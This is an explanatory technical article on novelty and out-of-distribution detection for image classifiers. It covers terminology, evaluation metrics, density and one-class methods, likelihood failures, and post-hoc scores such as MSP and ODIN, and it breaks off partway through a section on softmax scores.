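# Novelty detection and out-of-distribution detection in image classification and object detection

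## What do novelty detection and out-of-distribution detection each look for?

Novelty detection and out-of-distribution detection are overlapping fields of machine learning that deal with inputs unlike those a model was trained on. In computer vision, the model is typically an image classifier, which is trained on many labelled examples to assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. No list covers everything a picture might show, and when a picture shows something that isn't on the list, an ordinary classifier still assigns it to one of the listed classes, often with a high predicted probability. Both fields look for ways to detect such pictures.

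Novelty detection is the older of the two. Its classical task is to decide whether an input differs in kind from a set of normal examples, without using class labels. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection got its name in the late 2010s and developed around classifiers. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source and classes as the training data. All other data are OOD, which in image work usually means images that belong to none of the training classes.

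Suppose a classifier trained on ten animals, including horses, receives four pictures: a horse in clear light, a horse in heavy fog, an okapi (not one of the ten) and a scanned page of text. A detector from either field should accept the clear horse and flag both the okapi and the page. The okapi is harder to detect because it has four legs and a head somewhat like a horse's. Researchers call unknown inputs near OOD if they closely resemble the training classes, and far OOD if they clearly do not, as with the page of text.

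Whether to flag the foggy horse depends on the definition. Early definitions of novelty include any input that differs enough from the training data, and a horse in thick fog can differ that much. Most current work on OOD detection for images would not flag it, and neither would the stricter modern definition of novelty detection, because it is still a horse and the classifier should recognize it. The two tasks also differ on the clear horse, even though neither flags it. A novelty detector only has to label it "normal", while an OOD detector works alongside a classifier that must still label it "horse".

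### From a picture to a score

A neural network first turns the pixels into a vector of numbers, called features, that summarizes the picture. The final layer then computes one raw score per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function converts the ten logits into ten probabilities. The probability of class k is exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)), where zₖ is the logit of class k. The ten probabilities always add up to one, so even when the picture shows an okapi, all of the probability goes to the ten listed animals.

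The exponential also magnifies differences between logits. If one logit is 3 and the other nine are 0, the top class gets a probability of 69%, and raising the 3 to a 6 increases that to 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, blame this fast growth for many of the confident mistakes that classifiers make. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class received an average probability of 91%. A high probability for "seven" is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the picture shows a digit at all.

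A detector computes a single number for each input, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. In image work, a high score usually means the input is familiar, so the detector accepts inputs at or above the threshold and flags the rest. The score may come from a classifier's probabilities (Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest one), logits or features, or from a separate model of normal data that involves no classifier. A post-hoc detector computes its score from an already trained classifier without retraining it. For any score, raising the threshold catches more unknown inputs but also rejects more known ones, so whoever sets it has to balance missed unknowns against rejected knowns.

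### Two kinds of shift

The dispute over the foggy horse can be described in standard terms. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that tried to standardize the field's terminology, defines them using probabilities. It treats data as draws from a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is its label. P′ is the distribution at test time. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the labels stay the same, so P′(X) differs from P(X) while P′(Y) equals P(Y). Fog, blur and a new camera all cause this. Under semantic shift, the labels change, so P′(Y) differs from P(Y), as when okapis appear.

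A change in P(Y) also changes P(X), because pictures of okapis do not look like pictures of the ten listed animals. This complicates detecting only semantic shift, since a detector that responds to any departure from P(X) will respond to fog as well as to okapis.

A change in P(Y) is a looser condition than researchers intend. If a test set held the same ten animals with twice as many horses, P(Y) would have changed, but there would be nothing new to find. Researchers mean a class outside the support of P(Y), that is, a label that never occurs in training, and Yang and colleagues use this definition when they describe what an OOD detector should reject. The boundary of covariate shift is also imprecise. In fog so dense that nobody could tell a horse from a cow, the label "horse" reflects where the camera was and hardly describes the image.

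Most researchers don't want OOD detectors to flag fog, because they want classifiers to handle it. Domain generalisation, a neighbouring field, aims to keep classifiers accurate when the look of the input changes but the classes do not, and a detector that rejected every foggy picture would waste that accuracy. Yang and colleagues therefore offer a second definition, under which OOD detection should find the inputs that a model cannot generalise to, or that its makers do not want it to generalise to. For most image classifiers, that means only new classes. For medical images, or where privacy is at stake, the makers may prefer a system that refuses anything that differs from the training data, including foggy pictures. The survey makes a similar allowance for agents trained to play one particular game. On this definition, whether the foggy horse is OOD depends on what the classifier is for.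 That seems right, though it also means that two papers can both be correct while using "OOD" for different targets.

### Where the names come from

Early work on novelty detection dealt more with industrial and medical data than with photographs. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, addressed industrial users' uncertainty about whether a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important possible source of errors. He developed a numerical procedure for assessing how novel an input is, and studied how novelty related to the reliability of the network's output, using a network that monitored oil flow in multiphase pipelines, which carry oil together with other fluids. In the same year, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty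 Detection*, fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the "normal" states of a system and drew a boundary around them, using the same threshold in operation as during training. They applied the method to medical recordings, treating epileptic seizures as the novel states.

The seizure work deals with one normal condition and rare departures from it. Pimentel and colleagues (2014) made that setting central in *A review of novelty detection*. They wrote that novelty detection "may be seen as" one-class classification, in which a model describes only the normal data. They explained that people use this approach when they have too few abnormal examples to model the abnormal classes directly, as with critical systems, which have many records of normal running and very few of failure. But their general definition was broader, covering test data that differ "in some respect" from the training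 data, which would include images that differ by fog.

The older literature also covered the ten-animal problem, not only single normal conditions. In their two-part review *Novelty detection*, Markou and Singh (2003) called the ability to identify unknown data a fundamental requirement of a good classification system, because test data sometimes contain objects that were unknown when the model was trained.

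Open-set recognition formalized that problem. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) observed that almost all visual recognition experiments had been "closed set", with every test class known at training time. As an example of the open-set case, they described a biologist interested in one species of fish, whose classifier must treat every other object in the water as a possible negative. An open-set system must identify the known classes and also be able to answer "unknown".

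One proposed measure of a test's openness is 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)), where each term is a number of classes and the target classes are those the system should identify. If the same ten animals are the training, target and testing classes, openness is zero. Adding ten unknown animals to the test raises it to about 18%, and adding eighty instead raises it to about 55%.

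Scheirer and colleagues explained geometrically why ordinary classifiers fail. A linear support vector machine, the standard classifier of the period, separates classes with a flat boundary and gives everything on one side the same label, however far it lies from any training example. A machine trained to tell dogs from birds and frogs may well label a raccoon as a dog. Scheirer and colleagues called the region far from known data open space, and defined open space risk as the share of the positively labelled region that lies there. They defined open-set recognition as keeping both this risk and the ordinary error on the training data low. Their method added a second plane, so that the region labelled "dog" became a slab between the two planes.

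The term "OOD detection" was the last to appear. Yang and colleagues date it to 2017, when Hendrycks and Gimpel presented their baseline paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, and they trace research on OOD detection to that paper. Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished detecting a classifier's mistakes on ordinary inputs, such as labeling a clear image of a horse as a cow, from detecting inputs that come from a different distribution from the training data. Only the second is OOD detection, although they used the same score for both.

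The founding paper used a broader definition of OOD than is standard today. Its OOD images were scenes, unfamiliar characters and random noise, which fit the current emphasis on new classes reasonably well. But its language experiments mostly involved covariate shift, since the original labels still applied to the OOD text. One experiment trained a program to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* and counted tweets and weblogs as OOD. Another trained a program to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones and counted reviews of other products as OOD. The restriction to semantic shift is a later convention. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers still do not follow it because they want to know when covariate shift occurs, as it can sharply reduce a model's accuracy.

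### Five tasks in one taxonomy

By 2021 researchers were using at least five names for similar tasks, and Yang and colleagues sorted the tasks by four properties. The two not yet introduced here are anomaly detection and outlier detection. Anomaly detection looks for departures from a predefined normality, and its standard test in vision is inspecting manufactured goods for defects. Outlier detection examines a whole collection at once and picks out items that differ markedly from the rest, for instance to clean a dataset before training. The other four tasks, including anomaly detection, use a training set and then assess new inputs as they arrive.

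| Task | Shift to detect | ID classes | Must ID inputs get a class label? | All test data available at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Covariate ("sensory" anomalies) or semantic ("semantic" anomalies) | Usually one; several count as a single whole | No | No |
| Novelty detection | Semantic | One or many | No | No |
| Open-set recognition | Semantic | Many | Yes | No |
| OOD detection | Semantic in most work | Many | Yes, except with density-based methods | No |
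| Outlier detection | Either | Whatever makes up the majority of the data | No | Yes |

The exception in the OOD row is for methods that estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution. These methods can work without a classifier.

The survey's examples with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show how slightly these tasks can differ. In one-class novelty detection, the system trains on one digit and flags the other nine. In multi-class novelty detection, it trains on six digits and flags the other four. Open-set recognition uses the same split but also requires the system to say which of the six digits it has accepted. In outlier detection, the system receives all the data at once, mostly images of one digit with a few others mixed in. A typical OOD test uses images from different datasets. The classifier trains on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten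 classes, and the unknown images come from another collection, such as SVHN.

By these definitions, the five names describe fewer than five problems. Novelty detection and semantic anomaly detection have the same definition, as Yang and colleagues say. They differ mostly in attitude, since people who look for anomalies tend to suspect error, fraud or malice, while people who look for novelties tend to want new material for the model to learn from later. Open-set recognition and OOD detection are also the same problem in image classification. They differ in how researchers build the tests, in whether it is acceptable to train on extra data from outside the known classes (open-set work discourages it), and in scope, since OOD detection extends to tasks such as giving one image several labels. For a user of the ten-animal classifier, the only distinction in the table with real consequences is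 whether the system must still name the horse.

### Rival usages

Many authors define these tasks differently. *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) treats novelty detection and OOD detection as the same task. Its example is a hotel robot that greets guests by name and has to notice that a person is new before it can ask for a name and learn the face. The detector scores an input's novelty against each known class and calls the input novel if the lowest score reaches a threshold. It also classifies the inputs it accepts, which the table above reserves for open-set recognition and OOD detection. The paper does distinguish novelty from outliers. A chief executive's salary, for example, is far from everyone else's in the company but isn't novel, because it surprises nobody. The paper also defines contextual novelty, in which a familiar thing appears in an improbable place, such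 as a deer on a crowded city street. None of the five tasks, as the table defines them, naturally covers this case.

Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use "novelty detection" only for the one-class problem. In their scheme, an open-set system is trained on K of the N classes in a dataset and tested on all N, and novelty detection is the extreme case in which K is 1. They distinguish it from anomaly detection by its clean training data, since the training data for anomaly detection may contain a few abnormal examples. But they note that the literature uses the two names interchangeably, and they review both in one section. The one-class sense is still in use. *A Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025) concentrates on methods that learn an explicit boundary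 around normal data, much as researchers did in the 1990s.

A paper with "novelty detection" in its title may train a detector on one class or on fifty, with or without labels, and the detector may or may not assign classes to the inputs it accepts. The description of the experiment shows which task the paper addresses more reliably than the title does.

Some of these fields may be merging or becoming inactive. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025) revisited the five tasks after the arrival of vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text and can classify a picture by comparing it with written class names. They conclude that the demanding problems are now OOD detection and sensory anomaly detection. The first version of the survey, from 2024, counted papers at leading venues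 that used such models up to June of that year: thirteen on OOD detection, six on sensory anomaly detection, two on semantic anomaly or novelty detection, one on outlier detection and none on open-set recognition, whose test designs OOD researchers had taken over.

Miyai and colleagues say that one-class novelty detection became inactive because scores on the common image tests had already reached about 99%. When there are several normal classes, the usual approach lumps them together, which is a poor match for CLIP because its strength is telling classes apart. The count of papers is decent evidence about research using vision-language models, but weak evidence about novelty detection as a whole, because it leaves out every paper that did not use such a model. Miyai and colleagues also say that the inactive fields have not come to an end and that harder datasets could revive them.

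The same models have also changed what "unknown" means. CLIP's training data were so broad that they may well have included okapis. For such models, Miyai and colleagues therefore define an OOD image as one that belongs to none of the classes the user has listed, so the okapi is still OOD, but only because the user didn't list it.

### AUROC and FPR@95

Papers mostly report results with two numbers. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a test contains 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images, and the detector gives each a score, with high meaning familiar. Pairing each ID image with each OOD image makes a million pairs. AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the ID image has the higher score, with ties counting half. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5, which many papers write as 100 and 50. The name comes from an equivalent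 method, which plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted at every threshold and measures the area under the curve. AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but less useful to someone installing one, who has to choose a threshold.

In image work, an accepted ID image counts as a true positive and an accepted OOD image as a false positive. To measure FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, the tester lowers the threshold until the detector accepts 95% of the ID images, here 950, and then calculates the percentage of OOD images it also accepts. At an FPR@95 of 40%, the detector rejects 50 of the ID images and accepts 400 of the OOD images, so nearly a third of the 1,350 accepted images belong to none of the classifier's classes.

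Two detectors can have the same AUROC but very different FPR@95. Suppose detector A scores 900 of the 1,000 ID images above every OOD image and the other 100 below every OOD image. It ranks 900,000 of the million pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.9. To accept 950 ID images, though, the threshold has to drop below the scores of all the OOD images, so its FPR@95 is 100%. Detector B scores 100 OOD images above every ID image and the other 900 below every ID image. Its AUROC is also 0.9, but its FPR@95 is 10%.

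Neither number depends on how common unknown inputs are, although this affects what share of a detector's alarms are false. If the detector with the FPR@95 of 40% is given 10,000 ID images and only 100 OOD ones, it raises 560 alarms, of which 500 are false. A third measure, AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, does depend on these proportions. Precision is the share of the inputs put in the positive class that belong there, and recall is the share of the positive class that the detector finds. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the proportion of positives in the test, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without that baseline. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their newspaper-trained tagger on tweets, the AUROC was 80%. The AUPR was 98% with the ordinary words as the positive class, against 92% for guessing, and 41% with the words from tweets as the positive class, against 7.7% for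 guessing.

That example also shows that papers sometimes differ on which class is positive. Yang and colleagues treat the normal inputs as positive when they define these measures, while Hendrycks and Gimpel report AUPR both ways, and some papers count the anomaly as positive throughout. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, because reversing the signs of the scores and swapping the labels leaves every correctly ranked pair correctly ranked. It does affect FPR@95. With the anomaly as the positive class, the threshold is set where the detector flags 95% of the OOD images, and FPR@95 is the share of ID images flagged by mistake. Under that convention, detector A's FPR@95 falls from the 100% above to 10%, and detector B's rises from 10% to 100%.

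## Can a model of normal images recognise a novel one?

Suppose someone has only 5,000 photographs of horses and wants to flag any picture that doesn't show a horse. Without a classifier, the detector must rely on a model of the horse photographs themselves. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, sort most such detectors into three groups. Some estimate how densely normal images lie around the new one, some draw a boundary around the normal images, and some try to rebuild the new image and measure the error.

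### Estimating a density

A density p(x) measures how concentrated the normal data are around a point x. Integrating it over a region gives the probability that a normal image falls there. The density at a single point is not a probability and can exceed 1. The classical detector estimates p from the training images and flags x as novel if p(x) is at or below a threshold τ. The user picks a tolerable false-alarm rate, say 5%, and sets τ so that 95% of normal images have a higher density. The region where p(x) exceeds τ is then the smallest, by volume, that holds 95% of the normal data.

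Kernel density estimation, a standard method, places a small bump on every training example and averages the bumps. It works fairly well in a few dimensions, but the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions.

Flagging low-density images as novel also relies on an assumption about where novel images lie. Ruff and colleagues point out that kernel density estimation implicitly treats anomalies as equally likely to appear anywhere in the space of possible inputs. Real novel images, such as photographs of okapis or scanned pages, are not spread evenly across that space.

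### Drawing a boundary

A detector with one threshold needs only one boundary, so estimating the whole density is more work than the task requires. The one-class support vector machine looks for the boundary directly. It uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two images, to represent each image x as a vector φ(x) in a much larger space. It then separates the training images from the origin of that space with a flat boundary, as far out as possible:

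minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w sets the boundary's direction, ρ sets its offset, n is the number of training images, and ξᵢ measures how far image i falls on the wrong side. The detector flags x if ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ is below ρ. With the usual Gaussian kernel, an image unlike every training example has near-zero similarity to all of them, which puts it on the origin's side. The flat boundary in the larger space corresponds to a curved one around the normal images.

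Support vector data description (SVDD) uses a sphere with centre c and radius R:

minimise R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The constant ν, between 0 and 1, controls how many training images may stay outside the sphere. Raising R² by a small amount δ adds δ to the objective and subtracts δ/(νn) for each image still outside, so enlarging the sphere lowers the objective as long as more than νn images are outside. With n = 5,000 horse images and ν = 0.05, the best sphere therefore leaves out at most 250. SVDD can also fit its sphere in the higher-dimensional space defined by a kernel.

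Deep SVDD replaces the kernel with a neural network that learns the representation. *One-Class Classification* (2021), a survey, gives a version that keeps R and ν, and a simpler one for training data that are almost all normal:

minimise (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖².

W stands for all the network's weights and Wˡ for those of layer l. The second term, scaled by λ, keeps the weights small. This objective contains no radius, so the user sets one afterwards as a threshold on the distance to c. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) explains that the objective pulls every example towards the centre, whereas SVDD penalises only the examples outside its sphere.

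The resulting boundary encloses every image that the network maps close to c, and nothing in the objective makes novel images land elsewhere. A network that mapped every image to c would bring the first term to zero but detect nothing, a failure known as collapse. Designers leave out bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output, because a network with them can output c for any input. Deep SVDD is still not fully robust against collapse, according to *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). A milder problem is that the sphere can contain empty space, and a novel image that lands there passes as normal. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows a Deep SVDD sphere with a large gap of this kind.

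### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the image from that code. Training on images of horses reduces their reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the original image and x̂ is the rebuilt one. At test time, a large error marks x as novel. The code is meant to capture only the ways in which horses vary, so that the decoder rebuilds a page of text badly. This is not guaranteed, because a decoder that has learned to draw edges and textures may also rebuild things it never saw in training. Ruff and colleagues list good reconstruction of anomalies among the typical failures of this approach.

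A variational autoencoder treats the code as random, which makes it possible to estimate p(x) as well. In experiments that Ruff and colleagues cite, this estimate tends to detect anomalies less well than the probability of rebuilding x from its own code. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. Because a GAN gives no likelihood, AnoGAN, a GAN-based detector, searches for the code whose generated image best matches the test image. Its score combines the differences between the two images in pixels and in the discriminator's internal features.

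### One class against nine

The standard test of these methods consists of ten experiments on CIFAR-10, each with a different class as the normal one. When airplanes are normal, for example, the detector trains only on airplanes and must then rank test images of airplanes as more familiar than images of the other nine classes. Researchers average the ten AUROCs.

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) collected results from earlier papers, in which the one-class support vector machine averaged 58.8%, AnoGAN 61.8% and Deep SVDD 64.8%. With cars as the normal class, the support vector machine scored 40.9%, worse than guessing. All ten classes come from one collection, so simple pixel differences do little to separate them. For example, a cat can be closer in pixel values to a dog of the same colour than to another cat.

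Tack and colleagues' own method, also called CSI (contrasting shifted instances), raised the average to 94.3%. It builds on contrastive learning, specifically a method called SimCLR. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each training image by cropping, flipping and recolouring it. It then trains a network so that the features of the two copies point in nearly the same direction, while those of different images point in different directions. For a copy with features z, whose partner has features z⁺, the loss is

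−log [exp(sim(z, z⁺)/t) / Σ exp(sim(z, z′)/t)],

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, t is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, including the partner.

CSI also rotates each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats the rotated versions as different images, so that an upside-down horse, in effect, stands in for a novel object. An extra layer learns to predict the rotation. To score a new image, CSI finds its highest cosine similarity to any training image and multiplies this by the length of the new image's feature vector, because contrastive training tends to lengthen the vectors of familiar images. It repeats this for all four orientations and adds a term for how strongly the extra layer predicts the correct rotation in each.

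The gap between 64.8% and 94.3% partly reflects a larger network, but Tack and colleagues also compared methods on a single architecture. SimCLR alone reached 87.9%. When they trained it to treat rotated copies as the same image, the score fell to 76.5%, and when they used the rotations as CSI does, it rose to 94.3%. Using rotations this way depends on photographs having a right way up. For pictures of textures, which look much the same at any angle, contrasting rotations made detection worse, and adding noise worked better. CSI can therefore be trained without novel images, but its designer has to make a sensible guess about what makes an image abnormal.

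A test with many ID classes measures a different ability from a one-class test, even when both use CIFAR-10. If all ten CIFAR-10 classes are normal, the detector must accept both trucks and cars, although a car is novel in the one-class test on trucks. The normal data vary more, so a single compact description is harder to find. But the unknown images now come from other collections and may differ in much more than their class. Without using class labels, CSI scored 99.8% against SVHN, a set of house-number images, and 89.2% against CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs from a hundred other classes.

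### When unfamiliar images get higher likelihoods

Deep generative models revived the idea of thresholding a density, because several kinds can compute p(x) for whole images. One kind, the normalizing flow, passes an image x through a chain of invertible steps f to get a vector z of the same length, which should follow a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. The density is then exact:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

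The last term, the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of house-number images. They reported bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so lower means more likely. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model's log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits higher for an average SVHN image than for an average CIFAR-10 test image. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, averaged 2.958 on FashionMNIST test images and 1.833 on handwritten digits.

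The whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so a few odd images did not cause this. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones. Glow models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, also gave house numbers higher likelihoods. Flagging high likelihoods instead would not be a general solution, because a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods.

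They first suspected the volume term. In Glow, log p(z) was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term outweighed this difference. However, a version of Glow whose volume term was the same for every image still assigned higher likelihood to house numbers. For this version, they traced the higher likelihood to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log-density.

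A Gaussian shows how variance can have this effect. Its density is highest at the mean, so data that cluster tightly around the mean get higher densities than samples from the Gaussian itself. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 units from the mean.

### Three repairs

Typicality tests build on that observation. They accept an image only if its log-density is close to the average for normal images, that is, if |log p(x) + H| ≤ ε, where H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over normal data. They therefore also reject images whose likelihood is too high, which would include many of the house numbers. They cannot distinguish normal images from novel ones when the two have similar likelihoods.

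The likelihood ratio divides p(x) by the density from a background model, for instance one trained on noisy copies of the normal images. This is meant to cancel the features that make an image likely under both models, such as large smooth areas, and leave those specific to the normal data.

The input complexity method uses a file compressor as the background model. Its novelty score is −log₂ p(x) − L(x), where p(x) is the image's likelihood under the model of normal images and L(x) is its compressed size in bits. Simple images get high likelihoods but also compress well, so subtracting L(x) offsets much of the effect of simplicity on the score.

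Tack and colleagues gathered published AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10 without labels:

| Score | Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | PixelCNN++ | 8.3% | 52.6% |
| Likelihood | Glow | 8.3% | 58.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | PixelCNN++ | 91.2% | – |
| Input complexity | PixelCNN++ | 92.9% | 53.5% |
| Input complexity | Glow | 95.0% | 73.6% |
| CSI | ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 89.2% |

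The corrections work on images of house numbers, the case that made the problem famous. On CIFAR-100, where the novel images resemble the normal ones in style and complexity, correcting for input complexity barely improves detection with PixelCNN++ and gives a modest but useful improvement with Glow.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Better models may not fix these failures. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even detection based on the true density can fail, because the density's value depends on how the data are represented.

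If a pixel's brightness x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere, so no brightness looks unusual. If one camera stores x² and another stores √x, both files preserve all the information, but density rises where values are squeezed together and falls where they are spread out. In the first file, a dark pixel with x = 0.1 has density 5 and a bright one with x = 0.9 has 0.56. In the second, the dark pixel has 0.63 and the bright one 1.90. A density threshold would flag bright pixels in the first file and dark pixels in the second.

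Le Lan and Dinh argue that, given unlimited data and model capacity, reversibly re-encoding the data should not change which inputs count as anomalies. They prove that, under mild conditions, a reversible re-encoding can give the data almost any pattern of densities. One such re-encoding makes the density constant, so a typicality test accepts every image. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal and a novel point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) works through a similar failure with an example from physics.

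This argument shows that density alone cannot define novelty, but not that the choice of coordinates caused the SVHN result. Le Lan and Dinh discuss another explanation, that house numbers lie entirely outside the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images. A perfect model would then give them zero density, and the fault would lie in the estimation. They answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images would make the density positive everywhere. This is true, but the density of house numbers could still be tiny, so poor estimation remains a plausible explanation for ordinary pixel values.

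They suggest using ratios of densities instead. Re-encoding an image multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. However, someone must choose the background distribution, and that choice is an assumption about how anomalies are likely to look. Input complexity fits this scheme, with the compressor supplying the background distribution.

### Why the best density model need not be the best detector

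*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) mainly criticises detectors built on classifiers, but it also rejects p(x) as a detection score. A detector should estimate p(OOD | x), the probability that an input is OOD given what it looks like. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(x | OOD)/p(x), so p(x) is only the denominator.

In their one-dimensional example, ID data come from N(0, 1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data from N(2, 1). The points −2 and 2 have the same ID density, so a perfect model of the ID data gives them the same score. But the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density is exp(2x − 2), which is about 7.4 at x = 2 and 0.0025 at x = −2. If the two sources are equally common, a point at x = 2 has an 88% probability of being OOD, and a point at x = −2 has a 0.2% probability.

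Now suppose the detector scores x by its density under N(μ, 1), which depends only on the distance from x to μ. At μ = 0, the model matches the ID distribution exactly, and its AUROC is 85.5%. At μ = −1, the model is wrong, but its AUROC rises to 91.9% because it gives points to the left of 0 a higher density than points equally far to the right. As μ goes to minus infinity, the AUROC approaches its maximum of 92.1%, while the model's fit to the ID data becomes arbitrarily poor.

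The example is correct, but choosing μ = −1 requires knowing that the OOD data lie on the right. If they came from N(−2, 1) instead, μ = −1 would score exactly 50%, while the accurate model, μ = 0, would still score 85.5%. Someone who doesn't know which side to expect therefore has good reason to keep the accurate model. That model also provides p(x), the denominator of the ratio used by the best detector, but it provides no information about the numerator.

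Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real images. They fitted one Gaussian per class to features from an ImageNet classifier, as the Mahalanobis detector does. As they replaced the fitted covariance step by step with a trivial one, the model fitted ID data less well but detected unseen classes better. They also trained normalizing flows of various sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC.

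The final test used the Diffusion Transformer, a much stronger image generator trained on ImageNet. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to images, and its average error, the diffusion loss, approximates a bound on the likelihood. Used as a detection score, this loss worked fairly well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on pictures of textures. The model often restored noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on that collection. Reconstruction error had the same weakness in earlier, less capable models.

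That result counts against only one score from one diffusion model, and other detectors use such models differently. Li and colleagues cite two from 2023, including one that uses inpainting, where the model fills in a missing part of the image. The detector compares the filled-in part with the original to test whether the model can predict it from the rest of the image. A foreign object could fail that test even if its overall likelihood were high. But regular textures are also easy to fill in, so the test could miss them.

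## How does a classifier's output reveal an unknown class?

The detectors in the previous section model the normal images and mostly don't use class labels. Someone who already has a classifier for the ten animals can instead add a post-hoc detector, which takes less work because it uses the features and logits that the network already computes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "training-agnostic" for all methods that don't change the classifier's training, and "post-hoc" for the ones that also don't use test images to improve detection.

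Write h for an image's features and zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ for the logit of class k, with weights wₖ and constant bₖ.

### The top probability and its variants

The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel now usually goes by the name MSP, for maximum softmax probability:

S(x) = maxₖ pₖ, where pₖ is the softmax probability of class k.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) can still work when a classifier is overconfident, because a detector only needs familiar images to score higher than unfamiliar ones. If horses, a known class, typically get 99.9% and okapis, an unknown class, get 97%, a threshold of 99% separates them. But MSP uses only the highest of the thousand probabilities that an ImageNet classifier computes.

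ODIN (2018) divides the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, before applying the softmax, and alters the image slightly before scoring it.

The temperature T changes which logits most affect the top probability. At T = 1, the top probability is 0.881 for the logits (5, 3, −8) and 0.965 for (5, 1, 1), because it depends mostly on how far the top logit is above the runner-up. At T = 1,000, the order reverses, with 0.3350 for (5, 3, −8) and 0.3342 for (5, 1, 1), because the ranking depends almost entirely on the gap between the top logit and the average logit, which is 5 for (5, 3, −8) and 2.7 for (5, 1, 1).

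The altered image is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_top(x)),

where p_top is the top probability at temperature T. The gradient shows, for each pixel, which direction of change raises that probability, and ε is the size of the step. ODIN's score is the top probability for x̃. The premise, an empirical one, is that the same small step helps familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. Computing the gradient takes a backward pass through the network, and scoring x̃ takes another forward pass. The original method also chose T and ε on OOD samples, as Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, point out.

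GEN, a score from 2023, uses several probabilities at once:

S(x) = −Σ pₖ^γ (1 − pₖ)^γ,

with the sum over the most probable classes. With γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of 1% contributes 0.63 to the sum and a class with 0.01% still contributes 0.40. GEN is therefore sensitive to small differences among the losing classes, which barely affect MSP.

### What the softmax discards

Suppose a three-class classifier computes the logits (5, 1, 0) for one image and (2, −2, −3) for another. The exponentials of the first set are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1, so the top probability is 148.4/152.1 = 0.976. The exponentials of the second set are 7.39, 0.14 and 0.05, which add up to 7.57, so the top probability is 7.39/7.57, also 0.976.

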